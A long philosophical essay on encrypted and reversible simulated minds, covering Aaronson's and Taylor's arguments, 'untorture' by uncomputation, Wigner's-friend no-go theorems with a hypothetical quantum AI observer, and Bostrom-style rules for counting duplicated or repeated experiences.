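Aaronson argued that a computer has not solved a problem just because some observer inside it sees the answer. Otherwise hard problems would be trivial, because someone could put a quantum computer into a superposition of all the possible answers, with a simulated observer looking at each. One observer would see the right answer, but the person who posed the problem would have no feasible way to find out what it was. Aaronson concluded that the person who posed the problem has to be the one who sees the answer. Whether Alice has succeeded then depends on whether the encrypted Alice is the person who posed the problem, which is unclear.

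A commenter called Zeb doubted that she was. Gradually replacing her neurons with encrypted ones would require the decryption key, and anyone with the key can already read the emails. Aaronson suggested keeping the key during the replacement, throwing it away afterwards, and only then running the part where Alice reads the emails. Alice never had the key, but its owner could lend it to the surgeon for the operation.

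*Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (2023) suggests that the thesis should apply only when two observers can separate, then meet again and compare how efficiently they computed. This alternative condition avoids questions about identity.

The physicist Matt Leifer proposed a variant that challenges this condition. Suppose we encrypt everyone on Earth, or everyone who wants to know what the emails say. They can all talk to the encrypted Alice, and she can tell them. Leifer even suggested encrypting the whole ordinary world. Nobody would then be left outside, unable to get the answer. The observers could also meet again. A colleague who had spent a week outside failing to break the encryption could have himself encrypted, join Alice and compare notes.

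Aaronson replied that it might depend on whether there is consciousness inside the encryption. Gottesman didn't think the variant refuted the thesis either. He thought the hard problem was decrypting information about the message, which is normally the same as learning it but isn't here. His answer is better because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. The encryption was only supposed to prevent anyone from producing a readable copy of the emails outside the machine, and nothing the encrypted population has done makes that possible. But his answer allows that these people may have learned something, and Taylor's argument starts from that possibility.

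### Mind, reality and physics

The earlier steps of *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* conclude that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even after somebody destroys the key. Step 10 adds that such a mind knows things that nobody could efficiently work out from the present physical state of the universe. If you learned that you were in an encrypted computation, you would know what you seem to see around you, and you might also know the decryption key or the solution to some very hard puzzle. An agent who knew the state of every particle could not feasibly discover any of this, even with a quantum computer.

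In step 11, Taylor considers what this implies about reality. Taylor has already assumed that the physical facts fix the mental facts, so there is a function h from physical states to mental states. If step 10 is right, no efficient procedure computes h. Taylor then considers g, the function from states of reality to mental states. Reality may contain facts that physics omits. It may also have more computing power, for example if our universe is a simulation running on something stronger than a quantum computer. This leaves three paths.

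| Path | Could the computing power of reality efficiently find the minds in reality? | Could the computing power of physics do it, given all the facts about reality? | Taylor's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Mind exceeds reality |
| B | Yes | No | Reality exceeds physics in computing power |
| C | Yes | Yes | Reality exceeds physics in information |

On path A, an encrypted person's experiences are like mathematical facts that are very hard to calculate. The state of the world determines them, but nothing in the world has computed them. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory because it is as if an extra computation, perhaps a search through possible decryptions, were producing the experience even though it has nowhere in reality to take place.

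Path B provides somewhere for that computation to happen. Taylor compares us to creatures living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules and can be arranged to form a working computer. If the creatures encrypted their messages with RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, we could simulate their world and read the messages with a quantum computer. Something that computes more powerfully than our physics allows might be able to read our encrypted minds in the same way.

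On Path C, reality contains extra information that makes the minds easy to find, so finding them doesn't require a stronger computer. High-level patterns might exist in their own right, alongside the particles. Taylor loosely compares this to HashLife, a program that speeds up the Game of Life by storing large patterns as well as individual cells.

Taylor finds path A the least intuitive and tentatively accepts that either B or C is true, which would make strict physicalism false. She thinks B has the fewest conceptual problems, though she wonders why our universe seems limited to quantum computing if something stronger underlies it. She writes, "Honestly, I don't know what to think at this point." J Bostock, commenting on the post, found A the most intuitive.

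### Whether a hard computation has to happen somewhere

Much depends on Taylor's reason for disliking path A, which she explained further in a reply to another reader. When we see the result of a hard computation, such as newly mined bitcoin, we assume that the computation took place somewhere. If somebody's experiences are hard to compute, we should also ask where that computation takes place.

But the machine can produce the encrypted person's experiences without a hard computation. It runs the program in a feasible number of steps, and those steps are enough to produce everything the person thinks and says. Translating the machine's state into plaintext would take exponential time, but nothing in the person's life depends on anyone doing that. Similarly, the state of an encrypted hard disk fixes its contents even though reading them is infeasible, and we don't assume that the universe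 must decrypt them somewhere.

The person who knows the solution to a hard puzzle is no more mysterious, because encryption doesn't make anyone better at puzzles. If the encrypted Alice wants the shortest route through a thousand cities, she has to calculate it just as she would if she weren't encrypted, unless somebody has already put the answer in the ciphertext, as the sender did with the emails. A functionalist can therefore explain how she came to know everything she knows using only the computation that the sender and the machine carried out.

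### Rainbows

One reader objected that step 10 would prove too much. The complete physical state of the air, the water droplets and the light fixes how a rainbow looks to somebody watching. An outsider who knew that state might still be unable to compute the exact appearance efficiently, even with a quantum computer, but we don't conclude that the rainbow's appearance goes beyond physics. Something can be fixed by physics without being efficiently computable from it, and the reader thought that encryption only makes this more obvious.

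Taylor answered that the rainbow may not be hard to compute, since without encryption an agent who knew the state of everything might be able to calculate how it looked. This is a fair criticism of the example. Tracing light through droplets into an eye takes a lot of computation, but the amount grows manageably with the size of the scene, and the same is presumably true of the brain's response. Taylor agreed, however, that the same principles must explain both cases. If the appearance of a rainbow turned out to be intractable, she would treat it as another sign that there is more to reality than physics, not as a refutation of her argument.

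Taylor herself gave a better example for this objection than the rainbow, using Chaitin's constant, a number that has an exact definition but whose digits no program can compute. If we count the atoms in a table and take the digit at that position in the constant, the physical state of the table fixes the digit, although nobody can calculate it. Taylor found this unsurprising, but she thought the encrypted mind was different because somebody observes the facts in question. It is harder to deny that what a person is looking at is really there than to deny that an uncomputable digit is really present in the table.

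Her argument therefore assumes that a complete description of reality must make every observed fact efficient to find. The reader rejected this because limits on computation affect how observers get from one description of the world to another, and don't determine what the world contains. Another commenter pointed out that getting from particles to anything high-level always takes some computation. Encryption makes this step far harder, but in the commenter's view it doesn't add a new kind of step.

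Taylor reasonably replied that physicists leave out whatever they could in principle reconstruct from the smallest parts, no matter how hard the reconstruction would be, so they may be leaving out something real. This shows that their method could miss things, but not that it has missed anything here. For a functionalist, the encrypted person's belief that there is a wall behind them is a state of the machine with particular causes and effects, all of which a complete physical description already includes. An agent who has the description but can't tell that it describes a belief about a wall has failed to interpret it. The key would let the agent interpret it, but would add no new fact about what the machine is doing.

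So functionalists can accept path A with little discomfort. It is less attractive to people who think experience is more than the machine's causal organisation, but they already had reasons to doubt physicalism that don't depend on encryption.

### Working backwards to the key

Even the claim that nobody could efficiently find the mind depends on how much of the physical world the searcher may consult. Suppose somebody generated the key a century ago and later burned it. A complete history of the universe would still include the key in readable form. Searching that history would take a long time, but far less than trying every possible key.

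Taylor replied that this treats past states as if something had saved them. She also thinks a mind can't depend directly on the distant past, for much the same reason that it can't depend on a distant key. To avoid the problem, she imagines a machine whose memory started out random and happened to contain an encrypted mind, so nobody ever had a key. She admits this is very unlikely.

Another commenter pointed out that the agent might not need a history. In standard quantum mechanics without collapse, the present state of the whole universe determines all its earlier states. If quantum computers can efficiently simulate physics, they should also be able to simulate it in reverse, back to when somebody generated the key. The thesis that Gottesman's example was meant to protect therefore counts against step 10. To keep the step, Taylor would have to say that physics destroys information, as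 some interpretations of quantum mechanics hold, or limit the agent to part of the universe.

Taylor suggested that the heat from erasing the key could spread far away or even enter a black hole. No real investigator could retrieve it then. But step 10 is about an agent who already knows the state of the whole universe, including the heat, so the agent doesn't need to retrieve it.

She added that distant heat shouldn't matter anyway, because only local conditions can affect a mind. Here she confuses what determines a mind with what helps somebody learn about it. A detective may need a letter from another country to learn what a suspect was thinking, but the suspect's thoughts never depended on where the letter was. Likewise, the scattered heat could help the agent identify the key without affecting the encrypted person. Step 10 is much easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that nobody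 can efficiently read the mind from the machine and its immediate surroundings. But the encryption was designed to guarantee roughly that, and the claim gives us little reason to think physics leaves anything out.

### Joining the encrypted mind

One of Taylor's readers proposed that an observer with the public key could also, like Alice, encrypt a copy of themselves, feed it the successive states of the encrypted mind, and examine that mind from inside. If encrypted minds have experiences, as Taylor's argument assumes, the copy would learn what the other person was thinking. Taylor called this an interesting hypothetical, but said the observer would no longer be working only at the level of basic physics.

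The reader later worried that the observer might have only the evaluation key, which in some schemes may not be enough to derive the public encryption key. The observer doesn't need an encryption key in the toy scheme from the previous section. Multiplying any secret key by 0 gives 0, so (0,50) always decrypts to 1 and (0,0) always decrypts to 0. Anybody could write out a copy of themselves in such pairs, and the machine could combine it with the encrypted mind. The copy would start out readable, but its thoughts would become unreadable as soon as they depended on the encrypted mind's thoughts.

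The encrypted person's thoughts are therefore not completely private, because other people could come to know them by a feasible physical process, though they couldn't report back.

Taylor now seems less troubled by the case. In the discussion of her original post, she called encrypted consciousness paradoxical, partly because finding every mind in the universe would require a search. In 2026, commenting on Celene's blog post about consciousness, she wrote that she didn't think encrypted consciousness was paradoxical, and that a person could imagine receiving evidence that they were in an encrypted computation. She didn't mention the three paths in that comment, so she may still think that either B or C is true.

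## Whether undoing a computation undoes the experience

Encryption hides what a mind goes through, but the machine's history still contains it. Uncomputation removes every trace of the run from the machine. Suppose an operator simulates a person being tortured for an hour and then exactly reverses the simulation. We can ask whether the hour hurt while the program ran forwards, whether it hurts again while the program runs backwards, and whether it is still true that anyone was hurt once the machine is back in its starting state. These questions are easy to confuse, but they are separate. Someone could consistently say that the forward run hurt, that the backward run didn't, and that nothing can change either fact.

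### Untorture

In his 2014 talk, Aaronson suggested that reversing a simulation might undo a wrong as well as the memory of it. He was answering the objection that his arrow-of-time condition, which denies experience to reversible machines, would let people kill or torture a program that pleaded for its life. He asked what it would mean to kill such a program. The owner of an ordinary program could restore it from a backup, or uncompute any torture they had inflicted, which he tentatively called "untorture". If the program ran on a quantum computer and an operation U had killed it, the owner could revive it by applying U⁻¹, and could then repeat both steps. Aaronson concluded that only irreversible systems allow moral acts with irreversible consequences.

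Daniel Freeman agreed. He didn't see how running a torture simulation on a sealed, reversible computer could be any worse than writing down its initial conditions. This is surprising, because he also thought that simulated copies of himself would experience a conversation just as he does. If they would also experience torture as he would, running the simulation seems much worse than writing down its initial conditions.

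Restoring a mind from a backup doesn't undo its torture, because overwriting the tortured state leaves a trace in the surroundings, just as deleting a file does. Only uncomputation could leave the world as it would have been without the torture.

Aaronson makes a similar argument about Schrödinger's cat, which ends up in a superposition of alive and dead inside a sealed box. He claims that the experiment involves no cruelty. To prove that the cat was in a superposition, an experimenter must be able to distinguish the combination "alive plus dead" from "alive minus dead", and anyone with that much control over the cat could also bring it back to life.

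Equipment that can tell (alive + dead) from (alive − dead) can also be used to turn a dead cat into a live one. The dead state equals half of (alive + dead) minus half of (alive − dead). The equipment can be used to reverse the sign of (alive − dead) while leaving (alive + dead) alone, which gives half of (alive + dead) plus half of (alive − dead), the alive state. Aaronson asks in what sense the cat was ever dead if the experimenter could so easily rotate it back.

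The calculation is right, but it applies to death, not suffering. Death is bad for a cat largely because it cuts off the rest of the cat's life, so an experimenter who can restore that life removes most of the harm. Pain is bad while it lasts. If surgeons could revive every patient who died on the operating table, dying there would matter little, but any agony the patients felt before dying would be just as bad. Anyone defending untorture has to claim either that a reversible mind never feels anything or that completing the reversal changes what it felt.

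### Whether the past can stop having happened

When his audience raised the Holocaust, Aaronson accepted that destroying every physical trace of an atrocity would mean it had never happened. He added that we have no experience of events "unhappening", except perhaps in some quantum interference experiments.

Complete erasure would have to include light that has already left the Earth. Light that left in 1945 is now more than eighty light years away, and nothing can overtake it. Someone who wanted to send it back would have needed to put a mirror in its path in advance. The erasure would also have to include whoever carried it out. After an ordinary uncomputed run, the machine contains no record, but the operator still remembers running the simulation. If the operator also has the program and its starting state, they can work out everything the simulated person went through.

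The claim that an atrocity would "never have happened" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the past changes, so that someone is in pain at noon, but by evening it has become false that anyone was. This is close to a contradiction, because both statements are about noon. Or it could mean that whether someone is in pain at noon depends on the whole history of the universe, including the evening. That fits Aaronson's remark that we might have to look billions of years ahead to know whether something is conscious. But then reversing the computation doesn't relieve anyone's pain, because nobody was ever in pain.

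The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz defended a view closer to real change in the past in *On Determinism*, which began as a lecture in 1922. He thought that a statement about the future is not yet true if nothing in the present settles it. Similarly, he thought that a past event belongs to reality only as long as it still has effects. Once even an all-knowing mind could not infer the event from the present, we can't say that it happened, only that it was possible. He found this consoling because it meant that our worst moments of suffering and guilt might eventually disappear from reality as well as from memory.

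An uncomputed run seems to be an event that has run out of effects in Łukasiewicz's sense, unless an operator remembers it. That memory is an effect, so the run would remain part of reality. More generally, if physics never destroys information, as in quantum mechanics without collapse, the present state of the whole universe fixes its entire past, so no event would ever run out of effects.

His view also has a strange consequence for runs that someone manages to erase completely. Halfway through the reversal of an hour of torture, the machine's memory is exactly as it was after the first half hour, so only the traces of that half hour remain. If there are no other records, his view implies that at that point the person has suffered for only half an hour.

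Realists about the past say that an event doesn't need continuing effects to have happened. According to an essay on the Polish website Konfrontacje, the past still exists but is no longer present. Logicians dispute whether the past is fixed. Woleński (2018), in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, argues that we have no justification for claiming that every past state of affairs is determined. But doubting this general principle doesn't by itself give us a reason to think that a particular pain is no longer part of the past. The realist view is simpler, and it explains why an operator who looks at the clock after an uncomputed run finds that two hours have passed.

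### Pain that a drug makes people forget

Doctors can already remove the memory of pain. Daniel Dennett's *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978) discusses a fictional drug called an "amnestic". According to William Rapaport's summary on AskPhilosophers (2011), the drug paralyses patients, who still feel pain but can't show it and don't remember it afterwards. An anaesthetist had told Dennett that when doctors suspected a patient had been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine, which can block memory, to avoid trouble later.

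A post on the blog Conscious Entities (2013) describes a friend of the blogger who thinks that a completely forgotten pain is as good as one he never had. The friend admits that he would have minded at the time, but says he has nothing to mind now because his mind is in exactly the same state as if there had been no pain. This may be a good reason not to be upset afterwards, but it is no reason to think that the pain didn't occur, and the friend doesn't claim otherwise.

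Forgetting the pain later also gives no reason to fear it less beforehand, as Carbonell (2014) argues in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*. Memories, plans and character connect a patient about to have an operation to the person who will be awake during it, and a drug that acts later doesn't weaken those connections. The patient can stop worrying about being traumatised afterwards, but should fear the pain as much as if no drug were available.

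Evans (2024), in *What is it like to be unitarily reversed?*, applies this argument to an undone run. In his example, which the physicist Eric Cavalcanti suggested, someone enters a sealed laboratory knowing that she may be tortured there, depending on the result of a measurement. An experimenter outside will then reverse everything in the laboratory, including her. Evans thinks she should be afraid, because her connection to the person in the laboratory is the same whether or not the reversal happens.

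The comparison with drugs fails because a drugged patient, like someone who forgets a nightmare, leaves many records, from the hospital's notes to changes in the patient's brain. The woman in Evans's laboratory comes out in exactly the physical state in which she went in. So her mind is just as if nothing had happened, which isn't true of a drugged patient's. Evans thinks there may be no fact about what happened to her, depending on how we interpret quantum mechanics.

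Carbonell's argument can't settle that, because it assumes the patient will be in pain. It shows that if the forward run hurts, someone should fear that run even though it will be reversed. But it doesn't give a person who thinks reversible minds feel nothing any reason to reconsider.

### Running a mind backwards

In the backward half of an uncomputed run, the simulated person might have the same experience again, have it in reverse, or feel nothing.

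In *The Metaphysics Within Physics* (2007), the philosopher Tim Maudlin considered a reversed brain rather than a reversed computation. He imagined a duplicate of a person in whom every physical process runs backwards. Its retinas emit light instead of absorbing it. In its nerve cells, pulses travel up the output fibre to the cell body and leave through the branches that normally receive signals. Maudlin thought these processes are so unlike the ones in our brains that we have no reason to think the duplicate has any experiences.

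His argument doesn't apply easily to an uncomputed run on electronic hardware, where the operator reverses the order of the gates but the physical process still runs forwards in time. Each gate receives its inputs before producing its outputs, and no part of the hardware does anything as strange as a retina giving out light.

Undoing a computation runs the program backwards. In the forward half, a hot stove causes pain, and the pain makes the simulated person pull their hand away. In the backward half, the state with the hand pulled away leads to the state with the pain, which leads to the state with the hand on the stove. An experimenter could see the difference by removing the pain. In the forward half, this would change what the person did next. In the backward half, it would change the events that had supposedly caused the pain, so the stove might turn out to have been cold. A functionalist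 who defines pain partly by what it makes people do could conclude that the backward half contains no pain.

Another functionalist could reply that the steps are still linked in the same way, and that it shouldn't matter which comes first by the operator's clock. In a reversible program, each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so it determines both the state before it and the state after it. An ideal uncomputed run also looks the same played backwards. In the four-bit example without a copy, the third bit goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Anyone who thinks that experience doesn't depend on the direction of time therefore has to treat the two halves of the run alike.

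If the backward half contains experience, the person probably wouldn't notice anything odd. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that living things call one direction of time "the past" much as people call one direction in space "down". Down is towards the centre of the Earth, and the past is towards the less probable, more orderly state of their surroundings. In an uncomputed run, the machine's spare memory is blank at the start and end and fullest in the middle. On Boltzmann's view, the person in the backward half would therefore regard the end of the run as the past, and would seem to themselves to live through the hour in the usual order.

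Hemmo and Shenker (2019), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Psychological Arrow of Time*, think Boltzmann's explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how a brain would detect the arrow of time in its surroundings. They argue that the sense of direction must come from a physical asymmetry in the parts of the brain that produce the experience. In principle, somebody could then examine a brain at a single instant and tell which direction in time was its past.

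If something similar is true of a simulated person, reversing the order of the states wouldn't reverse how any of them felt. At each moment, the person would remember the stove and not the bandage, just as they did the first time. Having the experience in reverse would then seem to them exactly like having it again. (This applies the idea more widely than Hemmo and Shenker do. They presume that a pendulum clock has no experience of time, however well it distinguishes what it has done from what it will do next, and they say that a physical Turing machine is no different.)

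Evans considers two descriptions of the sealed laboratory. In the first, nothing inside has an arrow of time, because perfectly reversible evolution doesn't increase entropy. In the second, the laboratory has its own arrow of time, which points the usual way until the reversal starts and then reverses. The second is more plausible, because the entropy of a sealed system as a whole can stay constant while its parts become more disordered. A person in a sealed room would still get tired and fill the room with stale air.

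Evans also notes that an experimenter who knew the starting state could return the system to it without retracing every step. On a computer, this could mean flipping only the bits that differ between the last state and the first, which would leave no time for a second hour of pain. But the operator would need a list of which bits to flip, and that list would be a record of how the run ended. This is a problem for untorture, because retracing the steps removes the records but might put the person through the torture again.

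### Deutsch's note

The cases so far have involved a definite sequence of events to undo. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed an experiment in which an observer sees something, the experimenter undoes the observation, and a written record that it took place survives. The observer could be an artificial mind on a quantum computer. It looks at a particle in a superposition of "up" and "down" and writes that it saw one definite result, without recording which.

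| Step | Particle and observer's memory | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Particle in up + down, memory blank | Blank |
| The observer looks | Up with "I saw up", plus down with "I saw down" | Blank |
| The observer writes the note | As before | "I saw one definite result" |
| The experimenter reverses the looking | Particle in up + down, memory blank | "I saw one definite result" |

The note can survive because it is the same in both branches of the superposition. Xu, Steinberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) describe Deutsch's proposal in *No-go theorem based on incomplete information of Wigner about his friend* as a way for someone outside to receive the note without destroying the superposition. If the note recorded the result, "up" or "down", the reversal would no longer restore the particle. The note works like the copied output in Bennett's method, except that it contains no information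 about what the observer saw.

The experimenter then checks whether the particle is in "up plus down" or "up minus down". If the observation only created a superposition of two observers, the result is always "plus". If seeing the particle made it settle into up or down, the result is "plus" only half the time. In the second case, the chance of getting "plus" twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

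*A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023) calls this kind of reversal the "Wigner's enemy" scenario, because Wigner, the experimenter, destroys his friend's memory. It also points out that a friend who saw "up", and thinks this settled the particle's state, would expect the particle still to be up after the reversal, while Wigner would expect it to be back in the superposition.

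The note doesn't prove that the observer had an experience or that the reversal failed to cancel it. The observer would write the same note after seeing "up" or "down", so by the rules of quantum mechanics it will also write the note in a superposition of the two, whether or not there was one definite result. A machine without experience could also be programmed to write the note. Aaronson could accept that the result would be "plus" every time and still say that the observer was never conscious, because the experimenter was able to reverse it.

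### A theorem about undone thoughts

A more recently proposed experiment would test whether an undone thought could have had a definite content. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón, Ghafari and colleagues, in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019), derived limits that experimental results must obey if observed events are absolute facts, choices are free, and no influence travels faster than light. Quantum theory predicts results beyond those limits. The theorem requires an observer whose observation can be reversed, which isn't realistic for a human. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2023), therefore proposed using QUALL-E, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer.

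In the experiment, QUALL-E measures one of a pair of entangled particles and has a thought about the result, c, which is either +1 or −1. Alice, who controls the quantum computer, chooses at random between two options. She can ask QUALL-E what it saw and use c as her result. Or she can undo the measurement and the thought, then measure the particle in a different way and get a result a, also +1 or −1. Far away, Bob chooses at random between two measurements on the other particle.

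Suppose that QUALL-E's thought had a definite content even in the runs that Alice undid. Each of those runs then has both a c and an a, although nobody can now find out what c was. We can sort them into four groups according to these two values. Within a group, let B₁ be the average of Bob's results when he makes his first measurement, and B₂ the average when he makes his second. Both lie between −1 and +1. Now consider the sum

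S = cB₁ + cB₂ + aB₁ − aB₂ = c(B₁ + B₂) + a(B₁ − B₂).

This can't be more than 2. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, for example, the first bracket is 2 and the second is 0. The average of S over all the groups can't be more than 2 either.

Alice can't measure c in the runs she undoes, but she can in the runs where she asks. If her choice has no effect on c or on Bob's results, c will match Bob's results equally often in both kinds of run. Everything in S is then measurable, and S still can't exceed 2. The same limit appears in Bell's theorem about entangled particles. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) shows that quantum theory predicts 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitable measurements.

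If the experiment gave that result, at least one of the theorem's six assumptions would have to be false. Jones and Müller set out most of them in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024).

| Assumption | What it says | Who would give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | A free choice affects only what a signal no faster than light could reach | Believers in faster-than-light influences |
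| Physical Supervenience | A thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time | People who think that minds have no such location |
| Ego Absolutism | My communicable thoughts are real without qualification | Supporters of many worlds |
| Friendliness | The thoughts of others with human-level abilities are as real as mine | People who deny that a reversible machine has thoughts |
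| Human-level AI | A digital computer can run it | Sceptics about AI |
| Universal quantum computing | Very large, fast quantum computers are possible | People who think that large superpositions always collapse |

The theorem's six assumptions don't include the universal truth of quantum mechanics, so the theorem would apply even to someone who expected a better theory to replace quantum mechanics. Wiseman and colleagues also conclude that physicists can't just say that quantum theory needs no interpretation, because that popular view doesn't reject any of the six assumptions.

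Aaronson's view fits most naturally with giving up Friendliness, since QUALL-E has to be reversible for the experiment to work. Supporters of many worlds would instead give up Ego Absolutism. They would say that QUALL-E had both thoughts, one in each branch, before Alice undid them, so undoing a thought doesn't mean that nobody had it.

If we keep the other assumptions, a violation would therefore show that an undone thought in this experiment can't have had a single content that was a fact for everyone. It would not show that undone experiences never occurred. The theorem also raises no problem for an uncomputed run on an ordinary reversible computer, where the simulated person is never in a superposition. Evans makes a similar point about a sealed box obeying classical physics. After an extremely long time, the box would return almost exactly to its starting state and leave no record of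 what had happened in between, yet we would normally regard its earlier states as real.

Cavalcanti proposes that what happens to the reversed observer is real relative to her, inside what he calls a "Wigner bubble", but not relative to people outside. Evans suggests that her concern about her coming torture could be enough to make it real in this sense. That seems backwards, since people can fear things that never happen. Also, if her pain is real only relative to her, the experimenter has no clear reason to care or not to care about her.

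### Kent's objection and the state of the experiment

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the theorem needs another assumption, because the number of observers might change during the experiment. There could be one QUALL-E at the start, two after the measurement, each with its own definite thought, and one again after Alice's reversal. This could happen in a single world, without Alice splitting. Each thought would be absolutely real, but a run would have no single c by which to sort it.

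To make this plausible, Kent imagines a machine that makes a perfect physical copy of a man called Bob. Afterwards there are two people with separate experiences, and each can truly say that his thoughts are real without qualification. The possibility makes undoing look worse, because Alice's reversal would leave one person where there had been two, and that person would remember neither life since the measurement.

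Kent also objects to the theorem's use of the word "thought". Under this usage, anything with human-level cognitive ability has thoughts, so that people who disagree about consciousness can still accept the assumptions. But the reasons for taking those assumptions seriously, such as Descartes's certainty about his own mind, concern conscious thought. If QUALL-E could be clever without being conscious, its thoughts needn't be as real as ours in the relevant sense. A result about what QUALL-E thought therefore wouldn't establish whether it felt anything, including pain that was later undone.

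Experimenters have so far used much simpler observers. Bong and colleagues used the paths of photons as the observers and measured violations of the limits, but few people think that a photon's path has thoughts. The team suggested repeating the experiment with increasingly complex systems. Each violation would show either that one of the assumptions is false or that the system isn't an observer. William Zeng, Farrokh Labib and Vincent Russo pursue this approach in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024).

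The full experiment would be much harder. Wiseman and colleagues estimated the quantum computing resources it would need, which Kent described in 2023 as far beyond existing technology, though perhaps available eventually. Even with a large enough quantum computer, it might be hard to tell whether Alice had undone everything. Evans points out that the computer's clock would drift slightly, and that correcting the errors would require an irreversible connection to the outside. He leaves open whether this would count as a record. If the error correction worked, it would show that the machine had been running but not what QUALL-E had been thinking.

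## How many experiences a reversible or encrypted run contains

Suppose that a simulated hour of pain really does hurt, and that undoing the run doesn't change this. If the machine runs the hour, undoes it and runs it again, how much pain has there been? Answering takes a counting rule, and people who agree about everything else can choose different ones. There are at least four candidates:

- The forward rule counts every forward run, however often the machine repeats it.
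- The two-way rule counts every run in either direction. It suits someone who thinks that a mind running backwards feels as much as one running forwards.
- The record rule counts only what leaves a record.
- The once-only rule counts each distinct experience once, however often it occurs.

Everyday suffering doesn't help us choose among the four rules. People never live through exactly the same hour twice, and every hour leaves traces, so the rules always give the same answer for those hours.

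### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues against the once-only rule using two brains that exist side by side and are identical down to the last atom. Each would have an experience if the other didn't exist. Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that there are two experiences, against Unification, the view that there is only one experience with two physical bases.

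One of his reasons is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is nothing wrong with making it. The problem is worse in an infinite universe, where random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would already exist, so nobody could cause a new one.

A mailing-list member named Bruno replied in 2008 that this was wishful thinking. He thought ethics would survive even if every experience occurred, because some histories are rarer than others. He was right that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. But if a history's rarity matters, then so does how often it occurs, which contradicts Unification.

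Bostrom's other main argument concerns evidence rather than ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will believe it is 3.1 because their instruments are faulty. We normally ignore this because such observers are rare. If Unification is true, their rarity doesn't make their experiences rarer, because each exact experience of reading 3.1 exists once, just like each exact experience of reading 2.7. Someone who accepted Unification in an infinite universe would therefore need a new reason to trust the measurements that suggest the universe is infinite.

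The only defender of Unification Bostrom could find in print was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table. A surgeon swaps small matching parts until all the matter has changed places. Zuboff argued that if you are one of the brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side. He concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that there could be two streams of experience throughout, whichever is yours.

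Repeated runs are another problem for the once-only rule. It seems to imply that the second run of a program contains no experience because the first one took place, perhaps millions of years earlier, even though the machine does exactly the same thing both times. A defender could say that the two runs share one experience, so neither is empty. That sounds better, but it still implies that running a torture program a second time adds no suffering.

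The rule also needs a criterion for when two experiences count as one. Wegloop and Vach call experiences indistinguishable if the person can't detect a difference, as between eating 100 grams of chocolate and eating 99. But 99 grams is also indistinguishable from 98, and so on down to a crumb, so if indistinguishable experiences counted as one, eating 100 grams would be the same experience as eating a crumb. Requiring an exact match avoids this problem, but then a tiny difference can greatly change the total. If a stray bit slightly changed an itch in one of two otherwise identical runs, one hour of pain would count as two.

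### Fractions of an experience

If two computers running the same program have two experiences, there should be some point at which one computer becomes two. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer's copper wires lengthwise. The second computer must appear when someone slides insulation between the halves, because neither drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire nor moving the halves apart once they work independently changes the number of computers. Before the insulation is added, current can flow around a blockage in the upper half of a wire by passing through the lower half. Afterwards, each half can respond to its own inputs whatever the other half does.

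Bostrom thinks a second experience begins only when a large enough part of the computer works independently for long enough. Duplicating each logic gate separately and rejoining the outputs would not be enough, because a single gate is far too simple to have an experience.

Bostrom then argues that there can be a fraction of an experience. He considers a computer whose gates give the right output only 99% of the time, on a lucky run when they all happen to be right. If the gates gradually become less reliable, until their outputs are as random as coin tosses, the lucky runs go from running a mind to accidentally imitating one. Bostrom finds a sharp boundary between the two implausible, and no part of the mind disappears before the others. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so a run might contain 0.85 of a mind.

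A person whose pain had a quantity of 0.3 wouldn't notice, because it would feel exactly like a pain of quantity 1. There is less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers instead of two. Bostrom admits that this is puzzling, and someone could instead say that there is no definite answer about whether the computer is running the mind.

Fractional quantities of experience would weaken the argument that gradually encrypting a mind can't remove its experience. That argument relies on the assumption that someone whose experience was fading would be wrong to say that nothing had changed. If only the quantity fell, they would be right. But Bostrom's reason for a lower quantity is unreliable hardware, and an encrypted machine makes almost no errors. His argument is compatible with the view that an encrypted run contains less experience, but gives no reason to believe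 it.

### A life in eight segments

A reversible machine that keeps its whole history needs a lot of memory. In 1989 Bennett showed that a reversible machine can use much less by undoing and repeating parts of the computation. Once a run includes these extra steps, the rules for counting experiences begin to give very different answers.

Bennett compares his earlier method to crossing a river on stepping stones and then removing them. In the later method, the person has too few stones to reach the other side, so they have to pick up stones they have already crossed and reuse them further on. They can lay or lift a stone only while standing on the one before it, so lifting a stone in midstream means laying some earlier ones again.

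A simulated life can be divided into eight segments. Running a segment forwards stores a copy of the person's state at the end of that segment, along with the intermediate results used to compute it. Running the segment backwards removes both. To get through two segments and keep only the second copy, the machine runs segment 1, runs segment 2, and then runs segment 1 backwards, for a total of three runs.

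For four segments, the machine applies the same procedure to pairs. It completes the first pair, then the second, and then removes the stone at the end of the first pair by running the first stage in reverse. The full sequence is 1, 2, undo 1, 3, 4, undo 3, 1, undo 2, undo 1. Each of the three stages takes three runs, which makes nine. Eight segments take three stages of nine runs, or 27. Doubling the number of segments triples the number of runs, so 2ⁿ segments need 3ⁿ runs.

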